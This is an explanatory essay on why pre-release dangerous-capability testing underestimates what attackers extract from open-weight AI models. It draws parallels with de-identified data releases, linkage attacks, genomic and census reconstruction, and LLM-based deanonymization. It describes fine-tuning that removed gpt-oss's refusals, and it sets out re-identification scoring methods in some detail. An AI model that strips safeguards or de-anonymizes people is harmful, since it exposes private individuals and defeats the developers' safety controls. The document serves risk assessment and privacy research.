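# Why pre-release testing underestimates what attackers later extract from released AI models

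## What pre-release tests measure and what an open release hands over

A dangerous-capability test estimates how much an AI model could help someone do serious harm if it were released for general use. These tests commonly cover attacks on computer systems and the making of biological or chemical weapons. The developer uses the result to decide whether to release the model as it is, add safeguards first, or hold it back. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can change that decision later. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that the model uses to turn an input into an answer. Anyone can download open weights, run them on their own machines and train them further. The model may circulate for years, and people may apply methods to it that didn't exist when it was tested.

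### The parts of a test

A test of this kind has five parts: a set of tasks, a scaffold (software that gives the model tools, memory and a way of working through a task), a limit on computing, a score, and a threshold to compare the score with. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, gives a typical example in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. The 70 tasks cover skills such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. They range from 18 that suit someone with a technical background but little security experience to 8 for experts with ten or more years in the field. The model gets five attempts at each task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The score is the average success rate.

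AISI also runs longer exercises, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each run is limited to 100 million tokens, and the score is the average number of steps the model completes over ten runs. AISI notes elsewhere that limits like these keep tests affordable and comparable. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limits changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that a model can solve.

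AISI needed no threshold because it was comparing models with one another, but a developer deciding whether to release a model does need one. When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model against a level that its policy calls "High". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, towards creating a known biological threat. Nobody can test that directly, so OpenAI uses substitute tests. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one with 108 questions, which ask the model to fix laboratory procedures into which someone has introduced a serious error. Nineteen scientists with doctorates took the same test, and every model scored below their median of 42%. Such scores are evidence, but people still have to judge whether a model has reached High.

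Such a score is better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't. A model that solves a task without cheating or having seen the answer can do that task, but a model that fails might succeed with a different scaffold, limit or set of prompts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that leaves out how the testers worked is only a claim about a testing configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), on the governance of AI hacking tools, calls a provider's evaluation a lower bound on what the model can do. But the release decision needs an upper bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure for producing a number that the model's later scores will not exceed. Whether a real test produces such a number depends on how hard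 the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques. Testers write prompts that make the model plan or split up a task. They give it access to a command line or the internet, have it produce many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of it criticise one another. Testers with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples or rewards. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have.

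The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test gets out of a model and the best performance anyone could get out of it. The test cannot show the size of the gap because that best performance is unknown, but testers sometimes know that a gap exists. AISI acknowledges that its July 2026 comparison probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it did not tune its methods to them. When it repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones. This supports the ranking but does not eliminate the gap, because every score could rise without changing the ranking.

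The gap also depends on who the attacker is. A lone amateur with a downloaded model may get less out of it than the testers did, and a well-funded group may get more. A company that runs a model on its own servers controls who can use it and what they can do with it, but loses that control once it releases the weights.

### What the developer gives up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, sets out a scale of access to AI models. It starts with models that no outsider can use. Next come models that people can use only through an app, then models that customers' own software can query through a programming interface (an API), and then models that customers can fine-tune through an API while the company keeps the weights. Open-weight models give outsiders more access than any of these. Most are not fully open source, because their developers keep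 back the training data and code, but the weights are enough to run or modify the model.

Developers have good reasons to publish them. Users can keep sensitive data on their own premises, adapt a model to a small language or a specialised job, and rely on a version that no provider can alter or discontinue. Safety researchers can study the inside of the model. The price is a set of controls that the developer had before release:

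- **Monitoring.** The developer no longer sees what people ask the model to do, so it cannot spot patterns of abuse.
- **Blocking.** It cannot ban a user. Filters that screen requests and answers sit outside the model, and whoever runs the model can switch them off.
- **Patching.** It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and an attacker has every reason to keep the old one.
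- **Withdrawal.** Hosting sites can take a model down, which puts off casual users. Copies on private machines stay where they are.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the last point with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that once attackers have the weights, it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access.

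*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, divides potential users into four tiers, from ordinary users to actors with resources like a developer's. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish the result, which ordinary users can then run without any expertise. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models need so much computing and skill to run and fine-tune that the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This barrier is much lower for smaller models.

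### Removing refusals and raising ability

People who modify released weights may undo the training developers used to make the model refuse dangerous requests, which gives users access to what the model can already do. They may also train the model in biology or hacking to try to make it capable of more. Accounts of "jailbroken" or "uncensored" models often don't distinguish between these two kinds of modification.

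The clearest separation of a model's refusals from its capabilities comes from OpenAI's own staff. Before the release of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They first targeted the model's refusals, using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with mild tuning the model kept its performance on a benchmark of hard science questions.

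One of their tests shows how refusals can lower a score. It requires long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge of the subject. After fine-tuning, the model scored higher than the experts.

Wallace and colleagues then tried to raise the model's ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and fed it specialist data, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles. The cybersecurity half is the cleaner experiment because gpt-oss had no refusals to remove on those tasks. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose so little that the change could have been noise. In the simulated networks, every version of the model failed every exercise unless it got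 hints. Biology scores rose substantially, but Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the gain to the removed refusals and the browser. On all but one of the main biology tests, the fine-tuned model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below High.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a similar check on its open model Inkling. The company reports in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that versions trained to comply with harmful requests gave no new help on weapons or hacking tasks compared with existing open models. This is good evidence that compliance training alone did not uncover a large hidden ability in Inkling, but it doesn't show how much specialised training in those fields would add.

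An attacker can benefit from removing a model's refusals only once, and a careful tester can allow for this by removing them before testing. The gains from better tools, more computing power and further training can continue after release, with no obvious end point.

### One test, many later attempts

A pre-release test happens once, or a few times over some weeks. After that, people apply new methods to the downloaded weights, which stay the same. Developers of closed models face new methods too, but they can retest the model and tighten its safeguards.

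OpenAI's study of gpt-oss was unusually thorough. It assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars and used the company's best training methods, which few attackers could have matched in 2025, so the testers may well have been ahead of most real attackers for a time. But Wallace and colleagues list ways the testing could have fallen short. The training data was small and held no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. The scaffolds were simple, although published work had already shown gains from more elaborate ones. The testers also did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. Anyone who holds the weights can try to improve on each of these points. Most developers do much less testing than OpenAI did. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez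 and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of the evaluation practices it proposes, while most met none.

Publishers of personal data have faced this problem for decades. A hospital or statistics office de-identifies a dataset by removing names and altering details, checks it against the attacks it knows of, and publishes it. The published records stay the same, but outsiders gather more auxiliary information (facts from elsewhere that they can match against the records) and invent better ways of matching. In several well-known cases, they re-identified people in data that its publishers had considered safe. An open-weight release is similar because nobody can recall it, and the developer judged its safety by the attacks known at the time.

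To be useful for decisions about models, the comparison has to show how much more outsiders get out of a fixed model than its testers did, whether those gains level off, and how fast they come. Speed matters because defenders can prepare if the gains take three years, but can do little if they take three weeks.

The last question is whether a gain still matters when it arrives, and here models may differ from personal data. A medical record can harm the person it describes many years after publication. An ability that someone extracts from an old model adds little if newer models already offer it to everyone, and newer models come quickly. AISI found that the best open models of mid-2026 matched the hacking abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. But those newer open models can also have elicitation gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases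 in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one over successive releases.

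## How de-identified records were matched to named people

Many of the best-known re-identifications were linkage attacks. The attacker matches a dataset that has no names against a second source that has them:

1. List the details about people that the publisher left in the dataset, such as age or town.
2. Find another source that gives the same details next to people's names.
3. Take one record and look up everyone in the named source who shares its details.
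4. If only one person fits, put that person's name on the record. Everything else in the record now describes a known individual.

The attack fails if the named source leaves out the person the record describes, and it can produce a wrong name if the source instead lists somebody else with the same details.

### Governor Weld's hospital records

In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission of Massachusetts, which buys health insurance for state employees, gave researchers a copy of its medical records and sold another to industry. The records covered about 135,000 employees and their families, with nearly 100 fields for each visit. The Commission had removed names, addresses and social security numbers, which Desfontaines's *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes as in line with the best practice of the time. It left each patient's postcode, birth date and sex in the records.

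Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20. The list gave each voter's name, address, postcode, birth date and sex. William Weld, the state's governor, lived in Cambridge, and his records were in the insurance data. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six people on the list had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only Weld among them lived in his postcode, so Sweeney could link his name to his diagnoses, procedures and medication.

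None of the three details identifies anyone alone, but the combination often does. With two sexes, five postcodes and birth dates spread over a century, there are 2 × 5 × 365 × 100 = 365,000 possible combinations. Only 54,805 people were on the Cambridge list, so many of them shared their combination with no one else on it.

The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones argues in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012) that the voter list proved less than people usually assume. About 99,000 people lived in Cambridge and the list missed 45% of them, so an unregistered man could have had Weld's birth date and postcode. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that postcode. If birthdays fall evenly through the year, the chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's is (364/365)¹⁷³, or 62%.

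That figure is probably too low, because the voter list had already ruled out the registered men. About 35% of the city's adults were unregistered. If the same share of 50-year-old men in Weld's postcode were unregistered, about 61 remained unchecked, and the chance that none shared his birthday was about 85%.

News reports made the match secure. Weld collapsed at a graduation ceremony on 18 May 1996, and newspapers reported which hospital he went to, what tests he had, and that he left the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. Anyone could have looked for a record with those dates and that diagnosis. Barth-Jones concludes that the voter list was unnecessary and that an ordinary patient would have been much harder to find. He is right about ordinary patients, but the newspaper reports were also auxiliary information, and the Commission could control neither them nor the voter list.

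### How many people are unique

Sweeney went on to estimate, in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), that 87% of Americans could be singled out by their five-digit postcode, birth date and sex. The share fell to 53% with the town in place of the postcode, and to 18% with the county.

The 87% comes from a rough counting rule. For each postcode and age band, Sweeney compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For people aged 19 to 24, there are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a postcode had no more than 4,380 residents in that band, she counted all of them as likely to be unique. The rule overcounts, because if 4,000 people are spread at random over 4,380 combinations, only about 40% have a combination to themselves.

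Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, instead calculated how many people in each group would share a birthday with nobody else. They made up 63% of the population in the 2000 census and 61% in the 1990 census, which Sweeney had used. Golle could not fully explain why Sweeney's figure was higher, but suspected that coarser postcode data for 1990 played a part. Sweeney's counting rule would also have raised her figure.

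Being unique in a dataset exposes someone only if they also appear in a source that gives their name. In 2013, Sweeney and her team tried to identify volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had put their genetic and health data online. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that 579 of the 1,130 profiles included postcode, birth date and sex. The team put names to 241 of those 579, or 42%, using voter lists and other public records. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames.

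Publishers can defend against this attack by making the details coarser. In Golle's figures, the share of people unique within their postcode falls from 63% with a full birth date to 4.2% with only the month and year, and to 0.2% with only the year. Sweeney turned this idea into a rule called k-anonymity, which requires every combination of matchable details to appear in at least k records. With k = 2, a publisher might cut birth dates to the year and drop the last digit of the postcode so that every record shares these details with at least one other.

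The rule works only if the publisher knows which details an outsider could match. Sweeney states this assumption and admits it can fail, because a publisher cannot always know what each recipient knows. It is reasonable for a medical table with a few demographic columns, but was much less so for two datasets that companies released in 2006.

### The AOL search logs

In August 2006, AOL posted about 20 million search queries on its research site, with a number in place of each user's name. The release affected 658,000 subscribers, according to UPI's *AOL snafu disrupts Georgia woman's life* (2006). Within days, two New York Times reporters had identified one of them. Their article, *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006), describes searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people named Arnold, and for homes sold in a particular subdivision.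 These led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers.

The identifying details were in the searches Arnold had typed, and the logs had no column of birth dates or postcodes that could have been made less precise. AOL took the data down and apologised, according to iTnews' *AOL user identified from search records*, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

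### The Netflix Prize attack

On 2 October 2006, Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. To help contestants, it published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, made between December 1999 and December 2005. Each entry gave a film, a rating from one to five stars and a date. Netflix assured subscribers that it had removed all identifying information, and that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find their own records, because it had released less than a tenth of its data and altered some of it.

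Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, of the University of Texas at Austin, showed that this was wrong in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008). They first checked how much Netflix had altered the data. They got the true rating histories of two acquaintances and found both in the dataset. At most 1 of 306 ratings differed for one of them, and 5 of 229 for the other. Heavier alterations would have spoiled the data for the contest.

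Hundreds of people or more have rated all but the rarest films, so a subscriber can be identified only by a combination of films. Each person has rated only a small part of the catalogue, and these combinations differ greatly from one person to the next. For most subscribers, nobody else in the dataset had a set of films that was even half the same. In addition, 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the 500 most popular.

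The attack starts with a few facts about the target, which Narayanan and Shmatikov call "aux": some films, roughly how the person rated them, and roughly when. It then gives every record *r* in the dataset a score:

$$\text{Score}(\text{aux}, r) = \sum_{i \in \text{aux}} w_i \cdot \text{Sim}(\text{aux}_i, r_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\log n_i}$$

The sum runs over the films in aux. In the simplest version, Sim is 1 if the rating and date in the record are close enough to what the attacker believes, and 0 otherwise. *n* is the number of subscribers who rated the film, so a rarely rated film has more weight than a popular one. The attack on the Netflix data used a graded similarity, with separate terms for the rating and the date. A wrong fact lowers the true record's score but does not eliminate the record, so the method tolerates errors much better than an exact match like the one with the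 voter list.

The highest score is not enough for a match, because the target may not be in the published sample at all. The best record must also stand well clear of the runner-up:

$$\frac{\text{best score} - \text{second-best score}}{\sigma} \geq 1.5$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how widely they vary across the whole dataset. If the gap is smaller than 1.5σ, the algorithm returns no match.

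An invented example shows how the two rules work together. Suppose an attacker knows of four films that a colleague rated. The table shows which of them match in three records, with weights from base-10 logarithms. (Another base would rescale every score equally and change nothing.)

| Film | Subscribers who rated it | Weight | Record A | Record B | Record C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 100,000 | 0.20 | no | yes | yes |
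| Popular drama | 10,000 | 0.25 | yes | yes | no |
| Old documentary | 1,000 | 0.33 | yes | yes | no |
| Obscure import | 100 | 0.50 | yes | no | yes |
| **Score** | | | **1.08** | **0.78** | **0.70** |

Records A and B each match three films, but A scores higher because it matches the obscure import while B matches the blockbuster. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and every other record scores below 0.70, A leads B by three standard deviations, and the algorithm accepts A as the match even though the attacker was wrong about the blockbuster. If Netflix had left record A out of its sample, B would have the highest score, but it would lead C by only 0.8 standard deviations, and the algorithm would correctly return no match.

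Narayanan and Shmatikov simulated the attack by drawing records from the dataset, giving the algorithm a few ratings from each with errors added, and checking whether it found the right record. With eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and dates off by up to 14 days, it could single out 99% of records. With two ratings and dates accurate to within three days, it could single out 68%. For the other 32%, the attacker still needed about three bits of information, roughly equivalent to choosing among eight candidates. Without dates, an attacker who had six out of eight films right, all from outside the top 500, could identify 84% of subscribers.

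The researchers also tested whether publishing only a tenth of the records would protect people. They deleted the target's record and ran the attack again, and in most cases the algorithm correctly returned no match. Sampling therefore protected the people left out, but did little for those whose records were published.

A larger dataset would not have protected people much better either. Suppose every wrong record differs from the target's on at least half of the target's films. Each correct fact about one of those films, picked at random, then eliminates on average at least half of the remaining wrong records. With 480,189 records, 26 facts bring the expected number of wrong records left below 0.01. A dataset ten times as large requires only three more facts. Narayanan and Shmatikov prove a general version of this result. They needed far fewer facts in their experiments because most wrong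 records differ from the target's on much more than half of the films.

The 99% figure assumes an attacker who already knows eight of a subscriber's ratings, and doesn't measure how many subscribers faced such an attacker. To see whether such information was available in practice, Narayanan and Shmatikov used the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people publish film ratings, often under their real names. The site's terms restricted automated collection, so they sampled only about 50 users. Two of them matched Netflix records, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidates. For nearly all the other users, the gap was at most two.

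Nobody confirmed the two matches independently, but leads that large are very unlikely to occur by chance. One of the records held ratings of political documentaries and religious films that the user had not rated publicly. Narayanan and Shmatikov call this part a proof of concept and make no claim about what share of IMDb users an attacker could find. They worry more about an attacker with a particular target, such as a boss who has talked with an employee about films.

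### Four points on a map

Records of where people go are at least as distinctive as records of what they watch. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied mobile phone data made up of points that each gave a place and a time. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their finding that four points were enough to single out 95% of people.

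The share of people who can be singled out varies with the data. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that in phone records from Shenzhen, China, four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and further points raised the figure to only about 80%. People who seldom use their phones leave fewer points to match. A dataset's size offers limited protection here too. De Montjoye's group later modelled how uniqueness changes as a dataset grows and reached the conclusion that became the paper's title, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*.

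A unique location trail remains nameless until someone links a few of its points to a person. A home address and a workplace may supply two of those points, but other sources are harder to foresee. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* recounts that when New York's taxi records became public, outsiders could trace celebrities' journeys by combining the records with press photographs that showed the cabs' identification numbers. A reviewer who looked only at the taxi records could not have found those photographs.

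### What the publishers could not check

To protect the people in their data, the Massachusetts commission, AOL and Netflix removed names or replaced them with numbers. Netflix also relied on sampling and small alterations. These measures only dealt with fields inside the datasets, while the attacks used outside information such as news reports, a voter list and public film ratings. No publisher could have listed all the outside information an attacker might use.

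Auxiliary information also keeps growing after the records are published. A Netflix subscriber who rated old favourites on IMDb in 2010 would have made their 2005 record easier to find. Successful attacks add to this information, because once someone has linked a name to a full viewing history, that history can be used to recognise the same person under any later pseudonym. Narayanan and Shmatikov give the example of a subscriber who opens a new account under another name and can then never safely mention the films in her old record.

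Matching methods also improve. The idea that several ordinary facts can together identify a person was decades old by 2006, but earlier work had mostly applied it to demographic details. In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) look back at their earlier paper and write that "attacks only get better with time". They list later successes with credit card records, browsing histories and writing style, and Lermen and colleagues have since used language models to automate the matching of ordinary online posts. Narayanan and Shmatikov conclude that a publisher should have to show that nobody can link its records to people, rather than critics having to show that somebody can.

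That is a demanding standard, and Barth-Jones warns that exaggerated fears could prevent valuable medical research. His case is strongest for data with a few coarse fields, where Golle found that almost no one is unique. It is much weaker for records with hundreds of entries per person, because making a few fields coarser leaves the rest available for matching, and making all of them coarse enough to be safe would destroy much of the data's value.

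## How later techniques broke data releases that had been judged safe

Publishers who worry that someone will match their records to individuals often publish totals instead, such as the number of people over 65 on a street or the share of patients who carry a gene variant. No row in a table of totals belongs to one person, so statistical agencies and medical researchers long published totals in far more detail than they would have allowed for records. Geneticists in 2008 and the US Census Bureau in 2018 recovered information about individuals from such totals. Both used some outside data, but the decisive step was a new way of calculating with numbers that were already public.

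### Finding one person's DNA in an average

Human DNA varies at millions of known positions. At most of them, each of a person's two copies carries one of two variants, A or B, so a person's share of A at that position is 0, 0.5 or 1. Researchers studying the genetics of a disease measure hundreds of thousands of positions and look for variants unusually common among patients. By 2008 many of them published the share of A across all their patients at each position, partly to keep each patient's DNA private. They assumed that nobody could identify one person from an average over hundreds.

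Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that this was wrong. Their method requires the target's own DNA profile, the published averages, and averages for a reference population of similar ancestry. At each position *j* it compares two distances:

$$D_j = |Y_j - Pop_j| - |Y_j - M_j|$$

*Y* is the share of A in the target's DNA, *Pop* the share in the reference population, and *M* the share in the study. *D* is positive when the target is closer to the study group than to the reference population. For someone outside the study, *D* should average about zero. A participant's own DNA has pulled the study's average slightly towards them, so their *D* tends to be positive. The test combines all *s* positions:

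$$T = \frac{\bar{D} - \mu_0}{SD(D)/\sqrt{s}}$$

Here D̄ and SD(*D*) are the mean and standard deviation of *D* over all positions, and μ₀ is the mean expected for people outside the study, which Homer and colleagues take to be zero. A large *T* means the target was probably in the study.

Suppose a study has 1,000 participants, and half of all copies in the population are A at a given DNA position. A participant with two copies of A raises the study's expected frequency of A from 0.5 to 0.5005. Chance differences in who joined the study typically move it by about 0.011, or 22 times as much, so this position alone reveals nothing. But across many positions the chance differences largely cancel out, while the participant always shifts the frequencies towards their own DNA. The shift is about 0.045 standard deviations per position, so *T* is roughly 0.045 × √*s*. With 100 such positions *T*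 is 0.45, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 it is 4.5, which chance would produce about three times in a million. Real positions carry somewhat less information than this, because people inherit neighbouring ones together.

In simulations with the DNA profiles of 1,423 people, Homer and colleagues found that 50,000 positions were enough to detect someone who had supplied a thousandth of the DNA in a mixture. They then mixed real DNA in known proportions in the laboratory. In every mixture of more than 40 people, the test identified every contributor and no one else. In two-person mixtures it also flagged the contributors' parents and children, so an attacker could use a relative's DNA instead.

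If a study covers only people with a certain disease, anyone who detects that a person took part also learns that person's diagnosis. The attacker must already have a DNA profile of the target or a close relative, which limited the danger in 2008, but health agencies still restricted access to pooled statistics soon afterwards. The averages were unsafe because they were so detailed, and this test would have posed little risk to participants if a study had published only 100 positions.

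### Rebuilding census records from tables

The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim had proved in 2003 that detailed totals can reveal facts about individuals, even when the totals contain errors. Their proof concerns a database holding one secret yes-or-no fact about each of *n* people. Outsiders may ask how many people in any group have a "yes", and the database adds some error to each answer. If the errors stay well below √*n*, an attacker who asks about enough random groups can work out almost everyone's secret. For 10,000 people, errors much smaller than 100 therefore offer no real protection. The attacker looks for a list of secrets that fits all the answers. A list that was wrong about many people would give a visibly wrong total for at least one group, so any list that fits must be nearly correct.

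The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, or nearly 500 for each of the 308.7 million people it counted. Many described single census blocks, some of which have only one resident. Before making the tables, the Bureau swapped some households' records with those of households elsewhere. It considered even the swapped records too risky to publish in full, so it released only a 10% sample of them, with no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people. Yet it published block-level tables made from the same records with no further protection.

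*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes how Bureau staff and outside researchers turned 34 sets of these tables into equations and used commercial software to find records that satisfied them. For small blocks, a person could do this by hand. One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The tables show one man aged 67 to 69, one White man aged 67 to 69, and no Hispanic residents, so anyone who knows a man of that age on the block learns that his census record lists him as White and non-Hispanic.

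The tables determined everyone's block, sex and age band exactly, which left only race and ethnicity in doubt. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits the tables, and an attacker can confirm this without seeing any confidential data. The number of records an attacker can be certain of depends on how much the Bureau published. When the team left out two of the 34 sets of tables, it could be certain of only 83 million records.

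Muralidhar (2022) had objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each giving people different identities. This is a fair objection to claims about exact ages, because the block tables give most adults' ages only in bands. It fails for the 97 million people whose records have only one solution when ages are grouped into those bands.

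To attach names, the team matched block, sex and age against databases that the Bureau had bought from marketing companies around 2010. It then checked the race and ethnicity it had inferred for each named person against the real census. The inferences were right for 68 million people, or 24% of those in the commercial data. With names, addresses and ages as accurate as the census's own, the figure rose to 209 million, or 76%.

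### How much of it was luck

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, had already criticized the Bureau's early results, in which 46.5% of the rebuilt records matched a real person on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021), they pointed out that the Bureau had never compared this rate with guessing. They filled simulated blocks with random people and found that a randomly chosen age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right in 77.8% of cases. Guessing all of these would therefore match about 40.9% of records (0.526 × 0.778), not far below the Bureau's result. They also noted that the Bureau got more matches in large blocks than in small ones, as chance would produce,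 whereas reconstruction should work best in small blocks.

The Bureau's researchers found a serious mistake in the simulation, which Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) explain in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*. The simulation counted a guess as correct if it fitted anyone on the block, even someone already matched to an earlier guess. Under that rule, an attacker who guessed "50-year-old woman" every time would have scored 57%, although such women made up less than 1% of the population. The Bureau had matched each rebuilt record to at most one real person. The mistake invalidates the 40.9% figure, but Ruggles and Van Riper were still right that the Bureau needed a comparison with guessing.

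Abowd and colleagues later supplied one. The table shows how often each method's attempts to infer a person's race and ethnicity were correct.

| People and attacker's data | Reconstruction | Guessing the block's commonest group | Guessing in proportion to the block's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial data | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, best possible data | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
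| Most exposed people, commercial data | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Most exposed people, best possible data | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

For the population as a whole, reconstruction did about as well as guessing the most common group, so the national figures are poor evidence of a breach. Guessing works because most blocks are fairly uniform. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents reported being White in 2020, so a guess that a resident is White would usually be right, even if that resident hadn't answered the census.

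The most exposed people are those for whom such guesses fail. They differ in race or ethnicity from the most common group on their block, nobody else there shares their sex and age band, and only one set of records fits their block's tables. About 3.4 million people met all three conditions. With the best possible data, the attack made an inference about 2.4 million of them and was right 95% of the time. With the commercial data, it was right about 560,000 people, or only 0.2% of the population. But the Bureau had aimed its swapping at unusual households like these, and the swapping protected them badly.

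Ruggles and Van Riper also doubt that anyone would go to so much trouble to learn something as innocuous as age and race. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, adds that there is no documented case of an outsider revealing a named person's answers from the decennial census. Abowd and colleagues reply that the same method could expose more sensitive details, such as a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, although they did not try it. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, since attackers have little reason to announce a success and, as Jarmin and colleagues note, the Bureau generally does not confirm suspected breaches in public.

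### Differential privacy

After these results, the Bureau replaced its old protections for the 2020 census with a system based on differential privacy, a standard that Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006. A publisher who uses it adds random noise, so that the same data could lead to many different published results. The standard limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of each result:

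$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

*M* is the procedure that turns data into published results. *D* and *D′* are any two datasets that differ by one person's record, and *S* is any set of possible results. The publisher chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, including one person's record can make any result at most 1.105 times as likely.

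One person changes a simple count by at most 1, so the publisher can meet the standard by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, at a scale of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average. An error of that size hardly matters for a city, but it can be larger than the count itself for a small block.

Suppose an attacker is 50% sure that a certain person is in the data. After seeing results published with ε = 0.1, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure. With ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and with ε = 5 it is 99.3%. Each further release from the same data weakens the guarantee because the values of ε add up, so ten releases at 0.1 give the same guarantee as one at 1.

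The limit holds whatever the attacker knows and whatever method they use. Any attack, including one invented 30 years from now, has to start from the published results. If those results would have been almost as likely without a person's record, no later calculation can reveal much about whether that record was there. The publisher therefore doesn't need to predict future techniques or list the outside data that might exist.

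Abowd and colleagues tested the new system by applying it to the 2010 data. Their attack's success rate on the most exposed people fell from 95% to about 22%, roughly what proportional guessing achieves. Swapping half of all households would have badly damaged the data and still left the success rate above 76%. As critics point out, the new noise makes statistics for small places less reliable. Jarmin and colleagues answer that every method of protection sacrifices some accuracy, because accurate answers to an unlimited number of questions would amount to publishing the records.

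So far, nobody has an equivalent for open weights. A developer releasing a useful model cannot prove that later methods will extract no more than a stated level of hacking ability from it, so any assurance the developer gives depends on the methods its testers tried.

### What language models can do with ordinary writing

The attacks on film ratings, DNA and census tables all worked on structured data. Most online writing is free text, which for years protected people who posted under pseudonyms. A skilled investigator could often identify someone from scattered remarks about a job, a city or a hobby, but it took hours per person.

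Lermen and colleagues automated this work in February 2026. Their method uses language models to pull identifying details out of a person's posts, search a large set of named profiles for similar people, compare the best candidates in detail, and estimate how confident they are in the match. They tested it on users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then tried to match the users to their profiles again. At 99% precision, meaning that 99 of every 100 matches had to be correct, a method adapted from the Netflix attack found 0.1% of the users and the language models found 45.1%. Without the detailed comparison of candidates, the language models found 4.4%.

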